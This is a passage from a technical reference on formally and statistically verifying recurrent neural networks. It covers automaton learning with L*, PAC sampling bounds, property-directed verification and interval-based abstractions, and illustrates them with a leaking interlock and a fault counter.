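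Weighted automata can capture gradual changes that clustering hides. The leaking interlock, whose hidden number h shrinks by 1% on every tick, has an exact weighted automaton with two states. Its vector is (h, 1). A tick multiplies the first entry by 0.99, a fault sets it to 1, and a clear sets it to 0. But the vector can take infinitely many values, so an ordinary model checker cannot list them all. Bollig relies on an undecidability result for probabilistic automata that also applies to the larger class of weighted automata, although the leak is simple enough to analyse by hand.

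Large input alphabets are a separate problem, especially for methods that give each symbol its own matrix or transition. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses it with an algorithm that learns symbolic automata from recorded runs, even when the input alphabet is infinite.

### Exact for the automaton, estimated for the network

Given an automaton, a probabilistic model checker computes the probability of reaching a bad state exactly, apart from rounding error. The result applies to the network only to the extent that the automaton's transitions and probabilities match the network's behavior, and those transitions and probabilities come from a sample.

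Missing transitions are the most serious problem. In a detector such as *ReGA*, a transition that never occurred in the training data lowers an input's score and can help trigger an alarm. A model checker treats the same transition as impossible, so success at detection is no evidence that the chain is safe to use in a proof. When Du and colleagues call their chain an over-approximation, they mean of the behaviour they observed, not of everything the network can do.

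The leaking interlock shows that a computed probability of 0 can be badly wrong. In its 15-symbol recordings, a tick after a fault never leads to "go", so the learned chain gives that transition probability 0, and the model checker computes a probability of exactly 0 that the machine ever runs with a fault pending. If fault, clear and tick are equally likely, this is an excellent estimate for any short run, because the failure requires 69 ticks in a row, which have a probability of about 10⁻³³. But in a plant where nearly every input is a tick, the machine restarts about a minute after any fault that nobody clears.

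If a transition did not occur in n independent visits to a state, its estimated probability of zero can be replaced with an upper limit of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 visits the limit is 0.03%, which allows about 26 occurrences a day if the system visits the state once per second. The visits must also come from the inputs the system will receive in use, a condition that also applies to PAC guarantees.

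Even accurate probabilities reflect the inputs as much as the network. In the fault counter, the chance that a first fault leads to an overflow before the next clear is 1/8 when faults and clears are equally common, but one in a million when clears outnumber faults by 99 to 1. In both cases, the same network starts the machine every time it receives four faults without a clear. An engineer with good data on how often faults occur together may accept a low probability, but that probability does not account for a common cause that triggers all four faults at once.

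Probabilities are a better fit for systems that make random choices themselves. Language models usually pick each token at random from a distribution they compute. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) builds a Markov chain from this process, token by token, and checks it with the model checker PRISM. The paper applies this method to a GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps and had 100% test accuracy when it always chose the most likely token. The check measured how much probability the model still gave to plans that break the rules, which random sampling could produce. These probabilities come from the model itself, whereas the frequencies in a chain of clusters depend on which runs the analyst recorded.

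For a deterministic recurrent network, frequencies cannot give a bound on transition probability that holds for every hidden state in a cluster. On a given input, each hidden state either moves to a particular cluster or does not, so the probability is either 1 or 0. If a cluster contains both kinds of state, the only range that covers them all is 0 to 1, which is equivalent to keeping both transitions and dropping the probabilities. Learning from histories can suggest where to split such a cluster so that all the hidden states in each part behave the same way, but the analyst must then prove that they do.

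## Automata learned by querying the network, and their statistical guarantees

An analyst can avoid clustering hidden states by learning the automaton from the network's outputs on chosen input sequences. The learning algorithm never uses the hidden states, so it doesn't matter if some lie close together. The main difficulty is then knowing when the automaton is finished.

### The L* algorithm

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the output for a given input sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton gives the correct output for every sequence and, if not, returns a counterexample, a sequence on which it is wrong.

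L* records the network's answers in a table. Each row stands for an input sequence and each column for a continuation, and each entry is the network's output after reading the sequence followed by the continuation. L* treats sequences with identical rows as the same state until a new column gives them different entries.

On the interlock, L* first runs the network on no input, a fault, a clear and a tick, and the outputs are "go", "stop", "go" and "go". The "stop" differs from the output after no input, so the sequence "fault" becomes a second state. L* then runs the network on a fault followed by each of the three inputs. The output is "stop" after another fault, "go" after a clear and "stop" after a tick. Every output now matches one of the two states, and the table translates directly into the two-state interlock. The process takes seven runs of the network.

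The leaking interlock gives the same seven answers, and so does the fault counter, whose count overflows to 0 on the fourth fault. Only the equivalence query can tell these networks apart. For the counter, it can return four faults in a row as a counterexample, since the network then outputs "go" and the two-state automaton outputs "stop". L* adds this sequence and its prefixes to the table as rows. The rows for two and three faults both contain only "stop" so far, but one more fault gives "stop" after two faults and "go" after three, so L* adds the column "fault". The rows for one and two faults still match, but the rows that follow them after another fault, those for two and three faults, now differ, so L* also adds the column "fault, fault".

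| Input so far | then nothing | then fault | then fault, fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | go | stop | stop |
| 1 fault | stop | stop | stop |
| 2 faults | stop | stop | go |
| 3 faults | stop | go | stop |
| 4 faults | go | stop | stop |

The table has four different rows, one for each count, so L* proposes the correct four-state automaton, including the overflow. K-means merged counts 2 and 3 because their hidden vectors were close. L* separates them because the same further input can lead to different outputs from each. Kolen criticized extraction methods for ignoring this definition of a state.

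If L* gets correct answers to its membership and equivalence queries, and some finite automaton matches the network, it finds the smallest such automaton. The number of steps is polynomial in the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. Answering a membership query takes one run of the network. Equivalence queries are the obstacle, because for some common types of network no algorithm can answer all of them. The network may also match no finite automaton, in which case L* never stops, because every automaton it proposes has a counterexample.

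### Random sampling and the size of the sample

The simplest substitute for the equivalence query is to compare the automaton and the network on random sequences. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, settle for an automaton that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, with confidence 1 − γ, it disagrees with the network on a random sequence with probability below ε.

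The required sample size is easy to derive. Suppose the automaton is bad, meaning that it disagrees with the network on a random sequence with probability at least ε. The chance that one random sequence fails to reveal this is at most 1 − ε. The chance that m independent sequences all fail to reveal it is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). To keep this chance at or below γ, it is enough to take

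m ≥ ln(1/γ)/ε.

For ε = γ = 0.0005 this gives about 15,200 sequences, and the automaton and the network must agree on all of them. For ε = 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence it gives 3 billion, which would take 35 days to test at 1,000 sequences per second. Raising the confidence increases the sample relatively little because γ appears inside a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the sample by 2.3, whereas cutting ε to a tenth multiplies it by ten.

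L* usually proposes several automata before one passes, and each test could pass a bad one. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, follows Angluin in allowing the i-th test a failure probability of only γ/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most γ, but the i-th test needs a sample of (ln(1/γ) + i·ln 2)/ε sequences. With ε = γ = 0.0005, each test needs about 1,390 more sequences than the one before.

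To make sure that L* stops, Mayr also limits the number of states and the length of the queries. When L* reaches a limit, its last automaton has usually failed its test, but the result is still informative. If the automaton and the network disagreed on k of r sequences, Mayr puts the error below

(ln C(r, k) + ln(1/γ))/(r − k)

with confidence 1 − γ, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. Three disagreements in 199 sequences give a limit of 8.7% at 95% confidence. The formula is cautious, since an exact binomial calculation gives just under 4%.

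One of Mayr's experiments used an LSTM that misclassified 43% of test sequences. In 20 runs with ε = γ = 0.05, the method always reached its limit of ten states. It produced six different automata with 11 to 13 states, and each disagreed with the network on fewer than 5% of test sequences. The automata therefore closely matched the network's actual behavior, including most of its errors, as a verifier needs them to.

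### What the distribution hides

A PAC guarantee applies only to sequences from the distribution that produced the sample. Mayr describes the approach as distribution-free because it works whichever distribution that is.

If fault, clear and tick are equally likely, the 69 ticks in a row that make the leaking interlock fail have a probability of about 10⁻³³. The two-state automaton would therefore pass even the test with 3 billion sequences, and the PAC guarantee would be correct for that distribution.

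However, if 99% of inputs in use are ticks, the chance that the next 69 inputs after a fault are all ticks is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. About half of all faults would then end with the machine restarting itself.

Uniform random inputs are better than the plant recordings described earlier for finding the fault counter's overflow. A random sequence of ten symbols has a 14.5% chance of triggering the overflow, so 20 such sequences have a 96% chance of revealing it. The plant recordings contained it once in 1,000 sequences. Uniform sampling is good at finding failures that need an unusual mixture of inputs, but it rarely produces the long, monotonous runs that other failures need.

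If no sequence is more than K times as likely in use as in the test, an error probability of ε in the test means an error probability of at most Kε in use. This bound helps when the two distributions are similar. But if 99% of symbols in use are ticks and 0.5% are faults, a fault followed by 69 ticks requires a K of more than 10³⁰, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

Engineers can instead sample from recorded or simulated operation, using sequences as long as the real ones. Such a test would catch the leak quickly, but it would be less likely to include rare emergencies, and its guarantee would no longer hold if the plant or its operators began to behave differently.

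### Searching for disagreements

Random sampling is also slow to find a counterexample when the automaton and the network rarely disagree. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore compare the automaton from L* with a second one, built by dividing the network's hidden states into cells, starting with a single cell that contains them all. The method explores both automata in parallel and, whenever they conflict, runs the network on the sequences concerned. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the method splits a cell and starts exploring again.

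Each split normally adds one cell, but the first cuts the space of hidden states along up to ten dimensions at once, so that the two automata do not agree too soon on something trivial. In tests on 54 random regular languages, the method recovered the training language exactly 36 times, but this precaution failed once, when the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

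The advantage over random sampling is greatest when few random strings have the right form. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Within 400 seconds, L* with random sampling produced automata that handled nesting to a depth of two for the GRU and three for the LSTM. With the second abstraction, the depth was eight for both. Agreement with the networks on the training strings rose from 87% and 94% to 99.98%. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted and that random sampling had not found. K-means with up to 100 clusters failed to learn the language to any depth.

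Another LSTM learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, whereas random sampling found no misclassified string in 400 seconds. L* extracted a 134-state automaton whose accuracy was close to guessing. Weiss and colleagues report that such failures are common in networks with perfect test scores. For these networks, the method was more useful for finding counterexamples than for extracting automata.

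The search ends when the two automata agree, but their agreement does not guarantee that either matches the network. On the leaking interlock, for example, the first split falls halfway between h = 0 and h = 1. The method then tries every input from those two hidden states. A tick takes h from 1 to 0.99, which lies in the same cell, so the method explores no further. Both automata are the two-state interlock, and the method does not detect the leak.

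Conformance testing uses the proposed automaton to choose the tests. Each test starts with a sequence that takes the automaton through a chosen transition, continues with more inputs, and ends with a sequence that distinguishes the expected state from the others. Muškardin and colleagues applied this method to recurrent networks in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) and found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had accepted.

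Like exhaustive testing up to a fixed length, a complete set of such tests proves the automaton correct only if the analyst knows a limit N on the number of states the network needs. If the proposed automaton has n states, the middle parts of the tests must cover every sequence of up to N − n inputs, which is up to 68 inputs for the leaking interlock. An analyst who assumed a limit of 69 states instead of 70 would stop testing one tick before the failure and wrongly conclude that the automaton was correct.

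The correct limit is hard to know in advance, and here it would require more than 10³³ tests. In practice an analyst can run only a sample of them, which is not enough for a proof. The tests are still better targeted than purely random ones because they cover every transition of the automaton.

### Letting the property guide the search

Verification doesn't require the automaton to be right about everything. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), a preprint by Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, concentrates on the property at hand. The network either accepts or rejects each sequence, and the specification is an automaton that defines which sequences it may accept. The method alternates between learning and checking:

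1. L* proposes an automaton.
2. A model checker compares it with the specification.
3. If the check fails, the method runs the network on the counterexample. If the network violates the specification too, the method reports the violation and stops. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, so L* uses it to correct the automaton.
4. If the check succeeds, the method looks for a random sequence that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. L* uses any such sequence to correct the automaton. If the sample contains none, the method reports "satisfied".

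Step 4 looks for disagreements in only one direction because an over-approximation of the network is enough for a safety property.

The preprint compares this method with two simpler ones on 138 verification problems.

| Method | Violations found | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s |
| Random sampling alone | 122 | 92 s |

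Extracting first was the slowest method and found the fewest violations. It spends time modelling behaviour that may be irrelevant to the property. The property-directed method was more than four times as fast as sampling but found fewer violations. It missed at least 13, because every violation found by sampling comes from a run of the network and is therefore real. An engineer looking for faults could sensibly run both sampling and the property-directed method.

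In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for each verdict. A reported counterexample is certain, because the network itself has misclassified it. "Satisfied" means that, with confidence 1 − γ, the network violates the specification on a random sequence with probability below ε. Model checking in step 2 is exact, but the "satisfied" verdict can be no stronger than the random test in step 4. It also depends on the distribution that test samples from. By default, the test draws all symbols with equal probability and ends the sequence with a fixed probability at each step, so the method would report "satisfied" for the leaking interlock.

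The sample size in step 4 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed error rate can lie from the true one. It requires

ln(2/γ)/(2ε²)

sequences, or 16.6 million for ε = γ = 0.0005. This is over a thousand times the 15,200 derived above. The larger figure allows for any observed error rate, but here a test succeeds only if the observed rate is zero, so the smaller one is enough.

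The 2020 preprint swaps ε and γ in this formula. The mistake doesn't affect its experiments, which used equal values, and both the conference paper and the journal article, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), give the correct version. With unequal values, the preprint's formula can give too small a sample. For an error limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, it gives only 1,520 sequences, and a network that errs on 0.1% of sequences would pass that test 22% of the time, instead of at most 5%.

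One advantage of the learned automaton over sampling alone is that it helps find repeating faults. A counterexample often passes through a loop in the automaton, and repeating the loop produces longer sequences to try on the network. This revealed a repeating fault for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. In the fault counter, for instance, the overflow still happens if any number of ticks separate the four faults, and the tick appears in the automaton as a loop at each count. An engineer can learn much more about the cause from such a pattern than from a single misclassified sequence.

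### Learning only the errors

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use L* to learn an automaton of the network's errors instead of its full behaviour. The errors are the sequences that the network accepts but the requirement forbids. To answer a membership query, the method runs the network on the sequence and checks the sequence against the requirement. The method needs no model checker, and the requirement can be anything that a program can check on a single sequence, including nesting rules that no finite automaton can express.

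If the network meets the requirement, the set of errors is empty, so the correct automaton accepts no sequences. When the learned automaton accepts none and passes the random test, it gives the usual PAC guarantee, which again depends on the distribution. If it accepts any sequence, the network violates the requirement, because L* creates an accepting state only after the network has made an error. The automaton also shows approximately what the errors have in common, since it may accept some sequences that the network handles correctly.

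Learning the network's errors directly avoids many false alarms. Mayr and colleagues tested an LSTM that classified sequences of a cruise controller's actions with 99.91% test accuracy. The requirement was that braking may occur only after acceleration, with no other braking in between. When they extracted automata of the whole network, five of them violated the requirement. But the network rejected every counterexample, and two million random sequences for each of these automata revealed no real violation. Learning the errors directly gave an empty automaton in every run, meaning it found no violations, and took less than a second.

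Another LSTM screened the logs of a distributed file system for anomalies. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it never labelled an anomalous log as normal. Thirteen kinds of message had never appeared in the normal logs used for training, so Mayr and colleagues checked whether the network classified every log containing one as anomalous. The method found a violation within seconds on average. The learned automaton showed that the network could classify a log as normal if such a message was among its first two entries, which gives anyone trying to fix the fault a specific place to start.

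The method can also work where full extraction is too slow. For a classifier of DNA sequences, every attempt to extract a complete automaton ran out of time, but the set of errors appeared to be empty, and a random test with about 106,000 sequences supported this at ε = γ = 0.0001. The method can also compare two networks by learning the set of sequences on which they differ, which could be useful after retraining. In one example, two networks satisfied the same requirement with a PAC guarantee, but the method found that they disagreed on the empty sequence.

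### Estimating violations without an automaton

A guarantee based on sampling does not need an automaton. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) introduces RNN-ProVe, a method for agents that learn by trial and error and see only part of their surroundings. For a given situation, such as a robot next to an obstacle, it estimates the share of the hidden states the network could have in that situation that would lead to a forbidden action.

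The main difficulty is determining which hidden states are feasible, meaning that some real history could produce them. During training, RNN-ProVe records the hidden states that occur in each situation and uses these records to train a classifier. It then generates random vectors, keeps those the classifier labels as feasible, and runs the network for one step from each.

The classifier makes a large difference. In a navigation task on a 4 × 4 grid, the agent chose a forbidden action from 23.9% of all random hidden states but only 1.4% of the feasible ones. A slower method that computes the share exactly also gave 1.4%, but took 223 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for RNN-ProVe. On a 16 × 16 grid, the slower method did not finish within 45 minutes.

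The guarantee again comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The total margin of error is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that rate and the uncertainty in the violation estimate. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, RNN-ProVe needs about 10,400 samples to validate it and the same number to estimate violations, for a total margin of five percentage points at 99.9% confidence.

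These margins are wide for a safety-critical use. On the 16 × 16 grid, the estimate was 0.79% with a margin of 2.61 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require extremely large samples, because the sample size grows with 1/ε², where ε is the margin. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, compared with 3 billion sequences for a test that finds no errors.

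The estimate could also be off by more than the stated margin, because the classifier may accept infeasible vectors. On the 16 × 16 grid, it was wrong 1.64% of the time and accepted about 13% of the random vectors. If the same error rate applies to the random vectors, and every error is an infeasible vector being accepted, then about an eighth of the accepted vectors are infeasible. The estimate also weights equal volumes of hidden-state space equally, but in operation some hidden states occur far more often than others.

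A classifier trained on short runs can filter out the states that lead to violations. In the 15-symbol recordings of the leaking interlock, h never falls below 0.869 while a fault is pending. A classifier trained on them would probably reject 0.502 as infeasible, and RNN-ProVe would then report no violations. Without the classifier, about half of the random values between 0 and 1 would lead to "go" on the next tick. Most such alarms were false on the navigation grid, but here they would indicate a real defect.

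## Abstractions that cover everything the network can do

Sampling examines only some of a network's hidden states, so it can miss the few that lead to a violation. To rule out violations, an analyst can bound where every hidden state in a cluster might go next, including states that were never sampled. The resulting automaton over-approximates the network, so any safety property proved for the automaton also holds for the network.

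### From clusters to regions

The construction replaces each cluster with a region of a simple shape, usually a box, which consists of one interval for each hidden unit. It then works as follows:

1. Draw a region around each cluster, with some room to spare.
2. For each region and each input, compute a set that contains every hidden state the network could reach from that region in one step.
3. Add a transition to every region that this set touches. If part of the set lies outside all the regions, enlarge a region or add a new one.
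4. Give each region every output that the network could produce from a hidden state inside it.

Interval arithmetic provides the bounds for step 2. In an Elman network, each new hidden value is the tanh of a weighted sum. The sum is largest when every hidden value with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every one with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Because tanh is an increasing function, applying it to the smallest and largest possible sums gives an interval that must contain the new value. This takes little more computation than running the network for one step.

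The natural regions for the leaking interlock are [0, 0.5), where the output is "go", and [0.5, 1], where it is "stop". A tick maps [0.5, 1] to [0.495, 0.99], which overlaps both regions. The automaton must therefore allow a tick to lead from "stop" to "go" with a fault pending, and the safety proof fails. A tight box around the recorded hidden states, [0.869, 1], would also reveal the problem, because a tick takes 0.869 to 0.860, which is outside the box.

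The size of the leak makes no difference to this check. If a tick multiplied h by 0.999999999, a test would have to run for about 700 million ticks after a fault before the machine started. The region check would still fail immediately, because the image of [0.5, 1] would extend slightly below 0.5.

A different tick rule repairs the interlock. Let a tick replace h with 2h − 0.5, clipped so that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. This pushes h away from 0.5 instead of letting it drift downwards. Take the regions [0, 0.4] for OK and [0.6, 1] for FAULT:

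| Region | on fault | on clear | on tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.4] | 1 | 0 | [0, 0.3] |
| [0.6, 1] | 1 | 0 | [0.7, 1] |

Each region is invariant under ticks, and the two together are invariant under all three inputs. Because the network starts at 0, it never enters the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, so the analyst needs no region there. The automaton is the original two-state interlock, and the safety property holds for input sequences of any length.

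### Refinement after a spurious counterexample

A proof can fail even when the network is safe, because the regions may be too coarse. For the leaking interlock, the model checker returns the counterexample "fault, tick". Running the network on this input gives h = 0.99 and the output "stop", so the counterexample is spurious.

The analyst then looks for the step where the automaton's path diverges from the network's run. Only hidden states below about 0.505 fall under 0.5 on the next tick, and after a fault the network's hidden state is well above 0.505. Splitting [0.5, 1] at 0.505 separates the states that can reach "go" in one tick from those that cannot. The model checker now returns a fault followed by two ticks, which is also spurious, so the analyst splits again. After 68 splits, the counterexample is a fault followed by 69 ticks, and the network does output "go" on that input. By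 then the automaton has 70 states and is the exact countdown described earlier.

This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It resembles splitting a cluster when recorded transitions conflict, but it also works when the recordings contain no conflict, because its transitions come from bounds. It may never finish, because on some networks each split leads only to another spurious counterexample.

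The number of regions is the main practical obstacle, as it was for the classic grid procedure. Following the leak took 69 regions for a single hidden number, and a grid that fine over ten hidden numbers would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ cells. Splitting regions only where a counterexample requires it can keep the number far lower, but in the worst case it still grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Marzari and Marchesini make the same criticism of a 2021 method by Carr and others that extracts automata from trained agents, and say this problem limits the method to small networks.

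Boxes also fail to capture relations between hidden units. Suppose two units always add up to 1, and in one cluster the first lies between 0.6 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.4. The box around the cluster contains the point (0.6, 0), which no input sequence can reach. If the network would output "go" there, the result is a false alarm. Describing the reachable hidden states exactly would avoid such alarms, but is hard. Marzari and Marchesini prove that computing the exact volume of reachable hidden states that lead to a violation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

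### Unrolling

Other methods bound the hidden states step by step, without an automaton. Akintunde and colleagues introduced unrolling for recurrent networks in 2019. To check a property over T steps, unrolling makes T copies of the network and feeds each copy's hidden state into the next. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network that takes all T inputs at once, and existing tools can verify it.

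Verification time rises steeply with T. The unrolled network is T times as large, and the time to verify a feed-forward network can grow exponentially with its size. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, timed the 2019 tool on checking whether a simulated moon lander's tilt would be within a limit after a given number of steps. One step took about 23 seconds, and five steps took more than two hours. Six steps exceeded the 10,000-second time limit.

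A better encoding greatly reduces the running time. Hosseini and Lomuscio had earlier written the constraints for all the steps directly as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In a network with ReLU units, these variables record which units are switched on. This took 23 to 37 minutes for ten steps. The method in the 2025 paper first uses interval bounds to find units that are always on or always off, so that their variables can be removed, and takes seven to nine minutes.

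Such a proof covers only the chosen number of steps. A correct proof could show that the leaking interlock is safe for 60 steps, but the machine would still restart on the 69th tick after a fault.

### Inferred invariants

An invariant avoids the copying because only one step has to be checked. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) search for bounds on the hidden values and allow those bounds to widen steadily with time. They illustrate this with a network that has one hidden number v, which starts at 0 and becomes max(0, v + x) after each input x. The problem is to determine whether v can reach 16 within five steps if every input lies between −3 and 3.

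The proposed bound is v ≤ 3(t − 1) before step t. It holds before the first step, when v is 0. If it holds before step t, then afterwards v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for the next step. After five steps v is at most 15, so the answer is no. Both parts of the argument involve only one copy of the network, however many steps the property covers.

The tool has to find the slope of 3 by itself. If it tries a slope that is too small, the induction fails and it tries a larger one. If the slope passes the induction but is too large to prove the property, the tool tries a smaller one. With several hidden units, the bounds depend on each other, so the tool finds them together by solving an optimisation problem.

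Jacoby and colleagues tested this on networks that recognise speakers, asking whether a small change to the sound at each step could make the network score the runner-up speaker above the correct one. The tool proved this impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 cases, with a median time of about five seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive. On a smaller network, the tool verified 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. It proved fewer cases for longer inputs because its bounds keep widening, whereas the real hidden values usually level off.

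These bounds still apply only up to a length fixed in advance. Hosseini and colleagues look for sets that hold for all time, which the rest of this reference calls invariants. One search starts from the possible initial states and keeps adding the states reachable in one more step, until a step adds nothing new. On the repaired interlock, it would start with 0, add 1 because of a fault, and stop because no input leads to any other state. On the leaking interlock, each tick adds a new number, so the search would run until it reached the violation. Another search starts from all conceivable states and applies the update repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies the property.

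They applied both searches to agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. For an agent with two layers of 16 units, they proved within 12 seconds, for each of four angle limits, that the pole never tilts beyond the limit. For an agent with one layer of 32 units, the proof for the tightest limit took 41 seconds, but attempts to prove two looser limits ran out of time, even though those limits follow from the tightest one. The proofs cover runs of unlimited length, but they use a piecewise-linear approximation of the trigonometric functions in the cart's physics.

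### Tighter shapes

Much of the work since 2019 has tried to reduce the error in each step with shapes that fit more closely than boxes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) review the main line of this work in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*. POPQORN (2019) enclosed each nonlinear function between linear bounds and traced these back to the input. Cert-RNN (2021) tightened the bounds, and Prover (2021) chose them by linear programming. The resulting regions are polyhedra, whose flat sides can lie at any angle, so they can express a relation such as "these two units add up to 1". Separate work uses star sets, which describe a region by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far it extends along them.

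LSTMs are especially hard for these methods to handle because their gates multiply two curved functions. The product forms a curved surface, which the methods enclose between two planes. Prover fits each plane separately, while DeepPrism, the tool from the 2025 paper, fits both at once to keep the space between them small. On handwritten digits cut into four pieces, with a fixed limit on how much each input may change, DeepPrism proved 83% of cases for a one-layer LSTM, compared with 45% for Prover. DeepPrism's rate fell to 59% with three layers, and to 53% with seven pieces instead of four.

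*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) applies refinement to individual units. The linear bounds on a ReLU unit are loose only if its input could be either negative or positive. Splitting the problem into those two cases makes the unit exactly linear in each. In the paper's worked example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and its best rival at most 0.21, so the bounds don't prove that the correct class wins. After one split, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19 in one case, and at least 0.27 and at most 0.17 in the other, so the correct class wins in both.

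Every split can double the number of cases, and a network with 128 units that runs for 45 steps has 5,760 places to split. Lin and Hong therefore estimate which units affect the result most and split only those. They tested this on inputs that the linear bounds alone had failed to prove robust. It proved 59% of them robust for images read in eight steps, and for pen strokes it proved 30% at 30 steps and 14% at 45. For small LSTMs, the success rate was also lowest at the longest length, seven steps. An input that the method fails to prove robust may still be robust.

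### Why boxes can grow while the network contracts

Small errors in each step become serious when they build up over time. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a clear example with two hidden numbers. At each step the network multiplies its hidden vector by the matrix

0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]

and adds a small input. The matrix turns the vector by 45 degrees and shrinks its length to 0.6·√2, or about 85%. Old disturbances therefore fade quickly. If each input disturbs both hidden numbers by at most ε/2, the hidden vector never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero.

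A box grows under the same steps. Each step turns the square by 45 degrees into a diamond, and the smallest upright square around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the original. The shrinking and the widening together multiply the width by 0.6·√2·√2 = 1.2. The next step turns and widens the whole new square, including the added corners. After t steps the box extends 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) in each direction, which is 93ε after 20 steps and about 23,000ε after 50. This is the wrapping effect, known from interval arithmetic since the 1960s.

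Splitting the box would delay the growth, but using a disk instead removes it. A disk looks the same after any rotation, so in this example it shrinks to 85% of its size at each step, just as the vectors do. Xie and Alanwar found the same contrast in two trained state-space models whose hidden numbers rotate. With boxes, the bounds for almost every document became too large for the computer to represent once about 1,000 words of other text preceded it. With disks and the same weights, they proved that tiny disturbances could not change the predicted label for 89% of documents in one model and 93.5% in the other, even in the limit of an infinitely long preceding text.

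No such shape is known for networks with gates. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which the effect of disturbances dies out. Its reachable hidden states lie within a range proportional to the disturbance, but the box around them grows to a width of at least 0.94, however small the disturbance is. In their trained LSTMs and GRUs, boxes could not prove that the label would stay the same after even a tiny change to a single word 128 or more words before the end. Zonotopes, which are boxes that can tilt and have extra sides, worked at longer distances than boxes but took more computation. It is an open question whether some shape of fixed size works for gated networks at every length.

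### Certificates for inputs of any length

Boxes work best for networks that neither rotate nor mix their hidden numbers. Within a layer of Mamba or minGRU, a simplified GRU, each hidden number h follows its own rule h' = ah + u, where 0 ≤ a < 1 and both a and u depend on the input but not on h. For example, if a = 0.9 and u stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the box settles at [−1, 1], because 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 = 1. Once h is inside this box it never leaves, so the box covers input sequences of every length.

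Xie and Alanwar extend this to stacks of layers and to text that repeats. They trained small models to judge film reviews and placed copies of a passage from a software licence before each review. A certificate means that the label stays the same for any number of copies, even if someone replaces words throughout with near-synonyms. With ordinary training, at most 0.5% of reviews had certificates. When they added certification as a training goal, minGRU models reached 83.7% accuracy and had certificates for 72.2% of reviews. Mamba models kept nearly all their certificates when the preceding text got longer, but their accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

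A verifier usually wants a stronger statement that covers every sequence the permitted inputs can form. Xie and Alanwar also tested this, and obtained certificates for 85.5% of reviews with Mamba and 75.7% with minGRU when the preceding text could contain only one neutral word, repeated any number of times. They obtained none when the text could be any sequence drawn from eight different words. Even an interlock has three inputs, and a communication protocol may have dozens.

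A further problem for systems that must remember is that every stored value fades because a is below 1, as in the leaking interlock. Fading makes these certificates easier to obtain, since old text cannot change a label that no longer depends on it. The certified models with a limit on memory length kept no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 neutral words. On a separate memory task, models kept both their certificates and their memory only when the limit was twice the span they had to remember. The limit can be set this way when the span is known, but an operator may leave a fault pending for any length of time.

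The study also found that when training measures robustness only on short inputs, it can improve the score by making a hidden number change so slowly that uncertainty has no time to build up. The uncertainty returns on longer inputs. In an early set of runs, this problem accounted for most of the certificates lost because the bounds had grown too wide. Including the case of unlimited input length in training largely fixed the problem but somewhat reduced Mamba's accuracy.

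### Continuous inputs and lattice automata

The region method can handle continuous inputs, such as sensor readings between 0 and 10, because interval arithmetic can bound the next hidden state over an interval of inputs as easily as over an interval of hidden values. The automaton then needs transitions labelled with ranges instead of symbols.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* uses automata of this kind. The analyst first divides the inputs into a few classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The algorithm adapts Merrill and Tsilivis's state merging, but it labels each transition with a box around the inputs observed on it and each state with a box around the hidden vectors observed in it. If two runs pass through the same classes of input but end in different outputs, the division is too coarse and the analyst must refine it.

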